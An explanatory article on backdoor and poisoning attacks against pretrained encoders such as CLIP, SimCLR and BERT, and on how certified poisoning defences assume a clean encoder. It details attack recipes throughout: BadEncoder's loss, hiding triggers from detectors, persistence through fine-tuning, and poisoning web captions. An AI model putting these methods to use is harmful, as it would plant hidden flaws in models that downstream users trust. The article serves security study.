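# Poisoned pretrained encoders and the limits of poisoning certificates for downstream classifiers

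## What are a pretrained encoder and a poisoning certificate?

A pretrained encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Training a good encoder takes a lot of data and computing power, so a few organisations train encoders and publish them for others to build on. A user who wants to recognise road signs can take a published encoder and train only a small extra part, called the head, that maps feature vectors to sign names. The encoder and head together form a downstream classifier.

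A poisoning certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier's prediction on one input would have been the same if an attacker had added, removed or altered up to a stated number of training examples, whatever the attacker put in them. Researchers turned to these proofs because defences that had worked in experiments often failed once attackers adapted to them.

Several published certificates are for classifiers built on an encoder that someone else trained, often on data from the open web. The proof covers poisoning of the labelled examples used to train the classifier's head and treats the encoder as fixed. If someone has poisoned the encoder, the proof is still valid, but it may no longer protect the user.

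### Contrastive pretraining

Labels are expensive, and *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) cites an estimate of several million dollars for labelling ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 object classes. Contrastive learning avoids that cost by using the data itself to determine which inputs are related. It trains the encoder to place related inputs close together and unrelated inputs far apart.

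SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, needs nothing but images. From a batch of *N* images it makes 2*N*, by producing two random variants of each through cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two variants of one picture form a positive pair, and the other 2(*N* − 1) variants in the batch serve as negatives. The encoder turns every variant into a feature vector, and a small additional network, the projection head, turns that into a vector *z*. For a positive pair (*i*, *j*) the loss, which training tries to make small, is

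$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, −1 for opposite ones) and the sum runs over all the other variants in the batch. The numerator rewards closeness between two variants of the same picture. The denominator rewards distance from everything else, since each unrelated picture that lies near *z<sub>i</sub>* makes the sum larger and the loss worse. The temperature *τ* sets how sharply differences in similarity count. Because the positive pair also appears in the denominator, the fraction is a probability, and the loss amounts to a multiple-choice question: which of these candidates is the other version of this picture? With 8,192 images in a batch there are 16,382 wrong answers.

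The choice of variants matters a lot. Crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, so a network can match them by comparing colour histograms and learn little about objects. Chen and colleagues found that combining cropping with colour distortion worked far better than either alone. After training, they discarded the projection head and kept the encoder. A linear classifier on the encoder's features reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a standard ResNet-50 trained with labels.

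CLIP applies the same idea to pictures and text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text, with outputs in a common space. A batch of *N* pairs gives an *N* × *N* grid of possible matches, of which only the *N* on the diagonal are real. If *u<sub>i</sub>* is the vector for image *i* and *v<sub>j</sub>* the vector for caption *j*, the image half of the loss is

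$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i, v_j)/\tau)}$$

The loss is lower when an image lies near its own caption (the numerator) and higher when it lies near the captions of other images (the denominator). The text half of the loss compares each caption with its own image and the other images in the same way, and CLIP averages the two halves. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs.

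SimCLR and CLIP both learn what belongs together only from how their training data is paired. SimCLR generates each pair automatically from a single image, while CLIP uses images and captions that people have posted online, so a stranger on the web can have a small but direct influence on what the encoder treats as similar.

### From encoder to classifier

A zero-shot classifier needs no labelled examples. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and runs the sentences through CLIP's text encoder. A new image gets the class whose sentence vector is nearest to the image's vector. As Radford and colleagues point out, this is an ordinary linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without any of that benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images. It did badly on satellite photographs, tumours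 in lymph-node tissue and German traffic signs. On most datasets it scored 10 to 25 points below a linear classifier trained on the same features with full labels.

Users with some labelled data generally train a head. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) describes the two usual ways to do this. In both, the head is one fully connected layer added to the encoder, with one output per class, and the labelled examples are called fine-tuning data. In linear probing, the user freezes the encoder's weights and trains only the head, so any flaws in the encoder remain. In full fine-tuning, the user trains the head and the encoder's weights together, which tends to give better accuracy but takes much more computation. This changes the encoder, but the procedure isn't designed to remove flaws the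 user doesn't know about.

### Backdoors and targeted poisoning

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning degrades a model on all inputs, so victims can usually notice the drop in accuracy. Targeted and backdoor poisoning affect a small set of inputs that the attacker cares about. They can leave ordinary test accuracy unchanged, in which case the usual checks miss them.

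In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks a particular input *x*′ in advance and tries to make the finished classifier give it a chosen label *y*′. Nobody needs to modify *x*′ at test time. A backdoor is more general. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small checkerboard patch, and tries to make the classifier assign *y*′ to any image that carries it. Carlini and Terzis write the triggered image as *x* ⊕ *bd*. To use the backdoor later, someone has to add the trigger to the input, by sticking a patch on a real road sign or by editing the file.

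In ordinary supervised learning, an attacker can plant either flaw by mislabeling training examples. Contrastive pretraining has no labels, so the attacker has to influence where the encoder places an image and hope that a head built later by someone else assigns that location to *y*′. The 2026 paper *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* describes the result as a change to the geometry of the representation, whereas a conventional backdoor might alter only the decision boundary.

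The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered or targeted inputs that receive the attacker's label. For a backdoor, researchers add the trigger to a set of test images and count how many receive that label. A targeted attack concerns one input, so it either succeeds or fails on a given model. Carlini and Terzis therefore trained 32 models and reported the fraction on which the attack worked. A backdoor's success rate needs a baseline, because some triggered images already belong to the target class and a clean classifier will mistakenly assign a few others to it.

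### What a certificate proves

Let *D* be a training dataset and let *h*(*D*, *x*) be the label that a classifier trained on *D* gives to the input *x*. Write *B<sub>k</sub>*(*D*) for the set of all datasets that an attacker could produce from *D* with at most *k* changes. A poisoning certificate for *x* is a proof that

$$h(D', x) = h(D, x) \quad \text{for every } D' \in B_k(D).$$

The certified poisoning size of *x* is the largest *k* for which a method can prove this. It varies between inputs because some predictions are closer to changing than others.

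Papers differ in what they count as one change. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) counts each insertion, deletion or modification as one change. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) counts the examples that appear in one dataset but not the other, so modifying an example counts as two changes, one for removing the old version and one for adding the new. A certificate for 100 changes is therefore a stronger claim under the first definition than under the second.

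A certificate guarantees that a prediction stays the same under the attacks it covers. The prediction may still be wrong, but then it would have been wrong without the attacker too, as Rosenfeld (2020) explains in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*. Older work used similar terms for a different kind of guarantee. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) derived an approximate upper bound on a model's average test loss under the worst attack, which doesn't establish whether any given input is safe.

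The user can start from a *D* that is already poisoned, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) note for voting-based certificates in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. If the attacker made *k* changes to produce *D*, then the original dataset is within *k* changes of *D* and belongs to *B<sub>k</sub>*(*D*). The certificate therefore implies that the classifier gives *x* the label it would have given on clean data.

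### Proof by voting

The simplest way to get a certificate is partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi developed for deep networks. A hash function assigns each training example to one of *S* disjoint parts, the user trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote. Since an example's hash depends only on that example, inserting or deleting one example changes only one part, so it affects only one model and at most one vote. Levine and Feizi also sort the data and fix the random seeds, so that retraining on an unchanged part produces the same model.

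Take eleven models, eight of which label an image "cat" and three "dog". The proof assumes the worst, namely that an attacker who changes one example in a part gains full control of that model's vote. The most damaging use of a vote is to move it from the leader to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. One change can bring the count to 7–4 and two can bring it to 6–5, with "cat" still ahead. Three could make it 5–6. In general the leader keeps at least *V*<sub>1</sub> − *k* votes after *k* changes and the runner-up has at most *V*<sub>2</sub> + *k*, so the prediction is safe whenever

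$$V_1 - V_2 \geq 2k + 1.$$

In the example, the lead is 5 and the certified poisoning size is 2. A lead of 4 could end in a tie after two changes. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so they can still certify two changes when the leading class has the lower number.

No certificate can exceed about *S*/2, so a large guarantee needs many parts, but adding parts leaves less training data for each model. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, 1,200 parts gave 95.85% accuracy and certified half the test images against 448 insertions or deletions. On the harder photographs of CIFAR-10, 50 parts gave 70.16% accuracy and a median certificate of only nine changes. With 250 parts, the individual models classified just 35.17% of images correctly and disagreed more, and the median fell to five. A good encoder helps when training sets are small, which is the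 main attraction of building certified votes on pretrained features.

Bagging replaces the fixed parts with random samples. Each model trains on *m* examples drawn with replacement from the *n* available, and Jia, Cao and Gong compare the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> that such a model votes for the leading label and for the runner-up. For an attacker who modifies *r* examples, their condition comes down (apart from tiny rounding terms) to

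$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{n}\right)^m < \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2}.$$

The left side is the chance that a sample contains at least one poisoned example, so this is the vote rule with probabilities in place of counts. With *n* = 60,000, *m* = 100 and a gap of 0.8, it certifies a prediction against up to 305 modified examples. Nobody can train a model on every possible sample, so the user estimates bounds on the two probabilities from perhaps 1,000 models, and the certificate holds at a chosen confidence level, not with certainty.

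Nearest-neighbour classifiers can be certified without an ensemble. They find the *K* training examples closest to *x* and take a majority vote among their labels. A poisoned example can replace one honest neighbour and so corrupt one vote. Jia, Liu and colleagues showed in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that the same arithmetic therefore applies. Modifying a training example can corrupt only one vote here, compared with two in partition aggregation. Distance can be measured between raw pixels or between an encoder's feature vectors.

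To compare methods, researchers report certified accuracy at *k*, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified poisoning size is at least *k*. If a classifier labels eight of ten images correctly, and six of those eight have a certified size of at least 2, its certified accuracy at 2 is 60%. This figure is pessimistic because it is calculated as if the attacker could use the whole poisoning budget separately against each test image. Jia, Liu and colleagues give an example in which three poisoned examples can flip either of two predictions but not both. Certifying each input separately gives a certified accuracy of zero, although the attacker cannot reduce the actual accuracy below one half.

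The user can also apply these certificates to backdoors by treating the triggered image as the input *x*. The proof then shows that *k* poisoned examples could not have changed the image's label. This is reassuring only if the trigger has no effect when the training data is clean, an assumption that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) makes explicit. The assumption is mild for a model trained from scratch, at least when the trigger is a small patch. But in a model built on a pretrained encoder, the trigger could also have acquired its effect through the encoder.

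### One pipeline, two datasets

A downstream classifier depends on two datasets. Pretraining data *P*, usually large and unlabelled, produces the encoder *E*. Fine-tuning data *D*, much smaller and labelled, produces the head. For example, Liu and colleagues trained heads on 5,000 labelled images from the STL10 benchmark, using an encoder that OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Different people usually control the two datasets, and the user may never see the pretraining data.

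The definition of a certificate has room for only one dataset, and with this pipeline there are two candidates. Write *C*(*E*, *D*, *x*) for the label that the finished classifier gives to *x*. A certificate for the fine-tuning data proves

$$C(E, D', x) = C(E, D, x) \quad \text{for every } D' \in B_k(D),$$

with the same encoder on both sides. A certificate for the pretraining data would hold *D* fixed and let *P* vary, and with it the encoder. Neither statement implies the other. Nor would the two together cover an attacker who edits the encoder's weights directly and leaves both datasets alone, as Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) do in *BadEncoder*. Users who rely on the first statement alone need a further premise, that nobody has poisoned or tampered with *E*; this is the clean-backbone assumption.

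Language models are also trained on a large pretraining corpus and then on smaller datasets. Ghitu and Wicker, who extend the voting rule to generated text, focus on the smaller datasets. A claim of robustness to 100 poisoned examples is therefore incomplete without the dataset it applies to. The 100 examples could be among the 5,000 images used to train a head or the 400 million pairs used to train the encoder.

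## How can edited weights plant a flaw that every downstream classifier inherits?

Whoever supplies an encoder controls all of its weights. Jia and colleagues consider a provider who poisons an encoder before releasing it, and a third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it on a site such as GitHub. Neither sees the user's labelled data or interferes with the training of the head. With BadEncoder, the attack Jia and colleagues built, either one can still choose in advance which label the user's classifier will give to an image that carries a trigger.

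### What BadEncoder does to the feature space

The attacker starts from a clean encoder *f* and collects two sets of images. The shadow dataset *S* contains unlabelled images, which need not come from the encoder's pretraining data. The reference inputs are one or more ordinary images of the target class, such as a web photograph of a stop sign for an attack on a traffic-sign classifier. The attacker also picks a trigger *e*, by default a white square in the bottom right corner.

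Training then adjusts a copy *f*′ of the encoder. With a single reference image *r*, the loss has three terms:

$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

The attacker minimises *L*<sub>0</sub> + *λ*<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>1</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub>*L*<sub>2</sub> by gradient descent, with *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> both set to 1 by default. Jia and colleagues call *L*<sub>0</sub> and *L*<sub>1</sub> the effectiveness terms and *L*<sub>2</sub> the utility term.

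*L*<sub>0</sub> pulls the triggered images toward the reference image, whatever they depict. With *L*<sub>0</sub> alone, the encoder could also lower the loss by moving the reference image away from its class. *L*<sub>1</sub> prevents this by keeping the reference image where the clean encoder put it, among other images of the same class. *L*<sub>2</sub> does the same for all the clean images in the shadow dataset, so that a classifier built on *f*′ is about as accurate as one built on *f*.

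Jia and colleagues removed the terms one at a time, using an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for the ten classes of STL10. With all three terms, 99.73% of triggered images received the target label, "truck". That fell to 59.15% without *L*<sub>1</sub> and to 9.48% without *L*<sub>0</sub>, about the same as with a clean encoder. Removing *L*<sub>2</sub> cut the classifier's accuracy from 76% to 50%. It also cut the attack's success to 9.09%, because the classifier had become so inaccurate that it mislabelled the reference image.

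### Why a clean head inherits the flaw

That last result follows from some simple geometry. A linear head gives class *c* the score *w<sub>c</sub>* · *z* + *b<sub>c</sub>* for a feature vector *z* and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose that it correctly assigns the reference image to the target class *y*. Then *y* beats every other class *c* by a positive margin

$$m_c = (w_y - w_c)\cdot f'(r) + b_y - b_c.$$

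Now take a triggered image whose feature vector lies within a distance *ε* of *f*′(*r*). Its margin over class *c* can be smaller than *m<sub>c</sub>* by at most *ε*‖*w<sub>y</sub>* − *w<sub>c</sub>*‖. The head therefore assigns the triggered image to *y* as well whenever

$$\varepsilon < \min_{c \neq y} \frac{m_c}{\lVert w_y - w_c \rVert}.$$

The right side is the distance from the reference image's features to the nearest decision boundary. The argument holds however the user obtained the weights *w* and *b*. Collecting more data and checking every label by hand will move the boundaries, but a good head must still put genuine images of class *y* on the *y* side. If the triggered images' features are very close to those of one of these genuine images, the triggered images end up on that side too.

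A head with several layers draws curved boundaries, but the same reasoning holds with a different safe distance. If the two feature vectors are identical, any head must give the two images the same label because it receives the same input for both. Jia and colleagues used heads with two hidden layers, and the attack's success rate never fell below 93.96% when they varied the layer sizes, learning rate and length of training.

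BadEncoder maximises cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is equivalent to minimising distance. In *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues measured how tightly triggered images cluster in an encoder poisoned this way. The average similarity was 0.99 between two triggered images and 0.27 between two clean ones. For vectors of length 1, these are distances of about 0.14 and 1.21.

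The attack depends on the downstream classifier labelling the reference image correctly, which the attacker can't verify in advance. Jia and colleagues tried three pictures of trucks from the internet. The first gave a success rate of 99.73%, but the other two gave 11.64% and 0.23% because the classifier didn't recognise them as trucks. Using all three together brought the rate back to 99.24%, so an unsure attacker can supply several references. Jia and colleagues' main experiments used reference images that the classifier labelled correctly, so their headline success rates are conditional on correct labelling.

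### Results on small and large encoders

A classifier for the 43 German traffic signs in the GTSRB dataset, built on the poisoned CIFAR-10 encoder, labeled 98.64% of triggered test images "priority sign", compared with 2.79% with a clean encoder. Accuracy on clean signs was 82.27%, compared with 81.84% before the attack. In most of the experiments, the attack changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. The exception was SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the poisoned encoder was about ten points more accurate. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happened to suit its noisy images. Comparing test accuracy would have given a user no reason to reject any of these encoders.

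The attacker doesn't need data that resembles the encoder's pretraining data. When Jia and colleagues replaced the shadow dataset with 10,000 photographs of food, the attack still succeeded 93.27% of the time on traffic signs and 84.80% on house numbers. They also planted three triggers in one encoder, each aimed at a different task, with success rates between 93% and 100%.

BadEncoder also attacked two encoders that people use. On traffic signs, STL10 and house numbers, attack success rates were all above 98.9% for an encoder Google had pretrained on ImageNet and above 99.3% for OpenAI's CLIP. The CLIP attack used CIFAR-10 as the shadow dataset because CLIP's own training data wasn't available. The trigger was a 50 × 50 square, about 5% of the image.

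CLIP's zero-shot classifiers also inherited the backdoor. The attack altered only the image encoder, so the sentence vectors did not change. It moved the vectors of triggered images close to the vector of the target class's sentence, and the classifier labeled 99.82% of triggered traffic signs "stop sign". Accuracy on clean STL10 images fell from 94.6% to 92.8%, one of the larger losses in the study.

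### Hiding the trigger

BadEncoder leaves traces in the feature space and in the image. The features of triggered images form a tight cluster, which makes the attack reliable but also conspicuous. Tao and colleagues compared the features of clean and triggered images using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points must move to match another. The distance was 0.1073, about 14 times the distance between two random batches of clean images. Some detection methods look for this kind of outlier.

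Tao and colleagues designed an attack called DRUPE to remove the anomaly. It adds a term that pulls the triggered images as a group towards the distribution of clean images. With that term alone, the encoder could also reduce the distance by squeezing the clean images together, so DRUPE keeps the spread of the clean images constant. It also makes about 50 cropped and recoloured variants of each reference image, pulls each triggered image towards the nearest variant, and pushes the triggered images apart from each other. The distributional difference was ten times smaller than in earlier attacks, and similarity among triggered images fell threefold, with comparable success rates. The attack still works because any position on the target class's side of the boundary satisfies the inequality above, and DRUPE spreads the triggered images across that region.

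A white square is also easy for a person to spot. Attackers of ordinary supervised classifiers have used subtler triggers, such as a slight warping of the whole picture, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, found that these work poorly on contrastive encoders. Contrastive pretraining makes the encoder insensitive to changes such as recolouring and blurring. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a trigger *T* is one of those changes, a perfectly trained encoder satisfies *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), so the trigger leaves the image's embedding unchanged. They also found that real encoders tolerate small changes that resemble the ones they saw in training, and most of the invisible triggers they tried were of this kind.

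Zhang and colleagues' own attack, INACTIVE, learns a trigger that avoids the problem. Its training rewards differences in hue, saturation and brightness between triggered images and the variants used in pretraining, and penalises visible differences between a triggered image and the original. The rest follows BadEncoder. They report an average success rate of 99.09%, with changes that people would find hard to see. The attacker has to know which variants were used in pretraining, but a provider already knows this.

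### A harder test for inheritance

These success rates depend heavily on the test. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen earlier attacks on CLIP with fixed targets such as "banana", and then checked whether the backdoor carried over to several different classifiers. Here are the success rates, in per cent, for four of the attacks. BadCLIP++ is the successor to BadCLIP, an earlier attack from the same group.

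| Attack | Zero-shot on ImageNet | Linear head on ImageNet | Linear head on CIFAR-10 | Zero-shot after clean fine-tuning of the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 88.97 | 1.38 | 3.98 | 53.21 |
| INACTIVE | 92.35 | 0.35 | 6.92 | 56.28 |
| BadCLIP | 98.81 | 76.00 | 8.06 | 92.50 |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99 | 87.43 | 47.80 | 99.99 |

The BadEncoder and INACTIVE backdoors almost vanish when a linear head replaces the zero-shot classifier, which is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect results in the original papers. The inheritance argument may explain this, because it requires triggered images to lie near something that the new head assigns to the target class. Jia and colleagues chose a reference image for each task and knew that the classifier recognised it. An attacker who fixes one target for all tasks can't be sure of this. Success against a zero-shot classifier doesn't guarantee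 success against a linear head either, since the zero-shot classifier only requires the triggered image to be close to the target's sentence. A linear head learns its boundaries from pictures, and CLIP may place pictures of bananas some way from the words "a photo of a banana".

The design of the two stronger attacks fits this explanation. BadCLIP optimises the trigger so that triggered images match both the target's captions and its pictures. BadCLIP++ also contracts the triggered images into one cluster and moves the cluster's centre towards the average feature vector of real target images. An average is safer to aim for than a single photograph, which might lie close to a boundary. Liang and colleagues also made the trigger look like a small QR code, covering about 0.5% of the image, and blended the target phrase into existing captions so that the poisoned pairs look less odd. They continued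 CLIP's training on 500,000 image-caption pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point.

Every downstream classifier can inherit the flaw when the mechanism's conditions hold, but a given attack may reach far fewer. Even BadCLIP++ had a success rate of only 47.80% with a linear head on CIFAR-10 and 65.03% in physical attacks.

### When the user's task has no such class

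An attacker who targets "banana" can still harm a traffic-sign classifier, even though the classifier has no "banana" label to output. If the triggered images share nearly the same features, the head will tend to give them all the same label, though not one the attacker picked.

Liang and colleagues observed this in a classifier for house-number digits. BadCLIP++ triggers produced the wrong digit in 84.76% of cases, and 76.85% of all triggered images received the same label. The classifier already got about 41% of clean images wrong, so the concentration on a single label is better evidence of inheritance than the error rate. When a task had a related class, the backdoor often carried over to it. On CIFAR-100, which has no banana class, 86.63% of triggered images fell into a category that Liang and colleagues had chosen as the nearest substitute.

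The attack can fail even when the user's classes have the same names as the attacker's. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) poisoned an encoder for house-number digits, then had the simulated user train on MNIST, which contains the same ten digits in handwriting. The success rate, which counted only images that the trigger had changed from another label to the target, was 45.22% on house numbers and 0.04% on MNIST. The user's classifier had learned the digits well, reaching 99.39% accuracy, but the trigger had almost no effect on images that looked so different from the attacker's.

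### When fine-tuning moves the features

Linear probing freezes the encoder, so triggered images keep the feature vectors the attacker gave them, but full fine-tuning can change those vectors. The inheritance argument then no longer applies directly, because it compares feature vectors from the encoder as it was before fine-tuning. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how the user's training affects it.

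Some backdoors disappear when users train every layer. Jin and colleagues cite Latent Backdoor, a 2019 attack whose success rate fell from 99% to 0% under such training. The last column of the table above shows a smaller drop for BadEncoder, from 88.97% to 53.21%.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, worked out what an attacker can do about this for language models. Let *L<sub>P</sub>* be the attacker's loss, which is low when triggered inputs receive the attacker's label, and let *L<sub>FT</sub>* be the user's loss on clean data. One step of fine-tuning with learning rate *η* changes the attacker's loss by approximately

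$$-\eta\, \nabla L_P(\theta)^\top \nabla L_{FT}(\theta).$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, this quantity is positive and the user's step weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, the step doesn't change the backdoor, and if they point the same way, the step strengthens it without the user knowing. Kurita and colleagues therefore add a penalty for opposing gradients when they poison the weights. The attacker doesn't have the user's data, but can estimate the user's gradient from a public dataset for a similar task.

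The attacker has a second advantage with language models, which store a vector for each word, because fine-tuning hardly changes the vectors of words that seldom appear in the user's data. Kurita and colleagues used rare strings such as "cf" as triggers. Before poisoning the model, they replaced each string's vector with the average vector of ten words associated with the target class, such as positive words for a model that rates film reviews.

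They tested the method on BERT, a widely used language model, and fine-tuned all of its weights on clean data. On film-review sentences, inserting the trigger changed 100% of negative verdicts to positive, compared with 4.2% for a clean model. The poisoned model's accuracy was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for the clean one. The attack worked just as well when the attacker had only reviews from a different website. The names of five technology companies also worked as triggers, so a firm could in principle have sold reviewers a model that always classifies text naming the firm as positive.

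Kurita and colleagues also found limits to the attack. Raising the learning rate from 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> and using smaller batches reduced the attack's success rate on film reviews to between 50% and 63%, and slightly lowered accuracy. This is roughly what we would expect, since the formula is only reliable for small steps. The attack was also weaker on spam detection. When the attacker had full access to the user's data, the trigger let 57.8% of spam through. With a substitute dataset the figure was similar, but the model's score on clean email fell from 99.0 to 68.8, which any user would notice. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam contains such strong signals that a few odd words can't outweigh them.

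Liang and colleagues later proved a related result for BadCLIP++. If the encoder places triggered images close enough to the centre of the target class, relative to that class's distance from other classes, the gradient of clean training doesn't oppose the backdoor. This is because training that keeps the target class's images together tends to keep the triggered images with them. The proof covers only small updates near the poisoned weights, and a user who trains hard enough can move the weights out of that region.

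Newer attacks survive ordinary fine-tuning much better, and they get there by different means:

- *Inject Once Survive Later* concerns models that control robots from camera images and instructions. The attack looks for parts of the model that change little when users fine-tune it and plants the backdoor only there. After clean fine-tuning, *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) reports success rates of 95.3% and 91.7% on two simulated benchmarks and 79.8% on real robot tasks. An earlier attack managed between 31.7% and 39.4%.
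- For language models, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) optimises the trigger itself so that its gradients agree with those of clean training. The backdoor persisted at 99–100% after further training on programming and mathematics problems. On one small model, success fell to 67% when that training updated all weights and included no examples of the original task, but the model's accuracy on the original task dropped to 81% as well.

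In the attack by Jin and colleagues, the user's own fine-tuning activates the backdoor. The attacker collects a small dataset that resembles the user's task, fine-tunes several copies of the encoder on it to imitate the user's fine-tuning, and looks for a trigger that works on all of the copies. The attacker then trains the encoder on the ordinary task and the backdoor together, and finally trains it to suppress the trigger's effect before release.

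On satellite images with 45 classes, the trigger worked on 0.01% of images in the released model and on 87.05% after the user had fine-tuned every layer on clean data. Four other attacks worked on between 2% and 22% of images after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to learning the ordinary task alongside the backdoor, which ties the trigger to features that the user's training is likely to keep. This method requires the attacker to guess the kind of task and have similar data, as its failure on handwritten digits shows.

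Full fine-tuning therefore can't replace the clean-backbone assumption. It defeats some backdoors and weakens others, and the user can't tell from clean test accuracy which kind, if any, was present.

### How altered weights reach a user

All of this requires the user to download the altered file. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who fine-tunes a backdoor into a clean encoder and uploads it to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site where anyone can publish. Kurita and colleagues suggest that the attacker could pose as a mirror for standard weights, or offer a version supposedly specialised for a field such as law or medicine. The specialised version is harder to check because there is no official file to compare it with.

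These are threat models, not records of real incidents. In the experiments described above, the researchers poisoned the encoders themselves and also played the user. The results show that a downloaded encoder can carry a working backdoor into a classifier trained on clean data, but they don't measure how often anyone has tried this on a public site.

A familiar publisher's name offers some protection if the user checks that the file really came from that publisher. The usual tool is a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. If the downloaded file matches the checksum on the publisher's own site, the user has the weights that the publisher released, which rules out the false mirror. But as Kurita and colleagues point out, the user can then trust the weights only as much as the original source. A matching checksum doesn't show that the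 publisher is honest. It also doesn't show whether an honest publisher built a specialised model on someone else's poisoned encoder, because it covers only the final file.

An honest publisher that trains its own encoder can still unknowingly release a poisoned one if an attacker has supplied poisoned examples for its pretraining dataset. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also include this attack, which works without touching the weights. A user who verifies that their copy of CLIP is identical to OpenAI's is still relying on the web data used to train it.

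## How can poisoned web data do the same without access to the weights?

In BadEncoder, the attacker writes a loss function that plants the backdoor. An attacker who poisons web data has no control over training and can only post examples that lead the encoder to learn the wrong thing under the developer's ordinary contrastive loss. With CLIP, a few false captions can be enough. Encoders trained on images alone have no captions to falsify, so the attacker has to exploit the way the training code crops and alters each picture. If either method places the embeddings of triggered images among those of the target class, a classifier head trained on clean data inherits the backdoor for the same geometric reason as with edited weights.

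### False captions

Suppose the attacker wants a photograph *x*′ of a dog to receive the label "basketball". Carlini and Terzis search the training data for captions containing "basketball" and add several copies of *x*′ to the dataset, each with a different one of these captions.

The CLIP loss does the rest. Let *u* be the vector for *x*′, *v*<sub>1</sub> the vector for its false caption and *v*<sub>2</sub>, …, *v<sub>N</sub>* the vectors for the other captions in the batch. If we treat similarity as a dot product and let *u* move freely, one step of gradient descent with learning rate *η* on the image half of the loss changes *u* by

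$$\Delta u = \frac{\eta}{\tau}\Big(v_1 - \sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j v_j\Big), \qquad p_j = \frac{\exp(u \cdot v_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(u \cdot v_k/\tau)}$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability the model currently gives to caption *j* being correct. At first *p*<sub>1</sub> is small, so the step moves the picture's embedding towards the false caption and away from the captions with higher probability. The steps shrink as *p*<sub>1</sub> approaches 1. Over many batches the picture is paired with several basketball captions, and the steps together move its embedding towards what those captions have in common. The embedding of "a photo of a basketball" is probably nearby, so a zero-shot classifier gives *x*′ the attacker's label.

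The loss could also fall without helping the attacker, if training moves the caption's embedding towards the dog picture's instead of moving the picture's towards the caption's. Carlini and Terzis use varied captions to discourage this, since it is simpler to move the embedding of one picture than those of many different sentences. Genuine basketball pictures with similar captions should also help hold the sentences' embeddings in place.

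To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger patch to many different pictures and gives each one a caption from the target class. The pictures have nothing in common except the patch, so detecting it is the easiest way for the encoder to match them to their captions.

Carlini and Terzis tested both attacks on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned images from the web. With three poisoned pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, 40% of the trained models gave the chosen picture the chosen ImageNet label. A backdoor needed about 300 pairs, or 0.01%, to reach a 50% success rate. Both attacks therefore fail at least half the time at these poisoning rates, which are often quoted as what it takes to poison CLIP. Poisoning did not measurably reduce the models' accuracy on clean images. Two triggered images had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary ones.

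Those success rates are for zero-shot classifiers. When Carlini and Terzis trained a linear head on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures, the targeted attack worked on the head exactly when it worked zero-shot. The backdoor sometimes worked zero-shot but not on the head, and they did not explain why. BadEncoder and INACTIVE showed the same gap in the comparison by Liang and colleagues. The explanation for that gap may apply here too, because false captions tie the trigger to the words for a class and not to its pictures.

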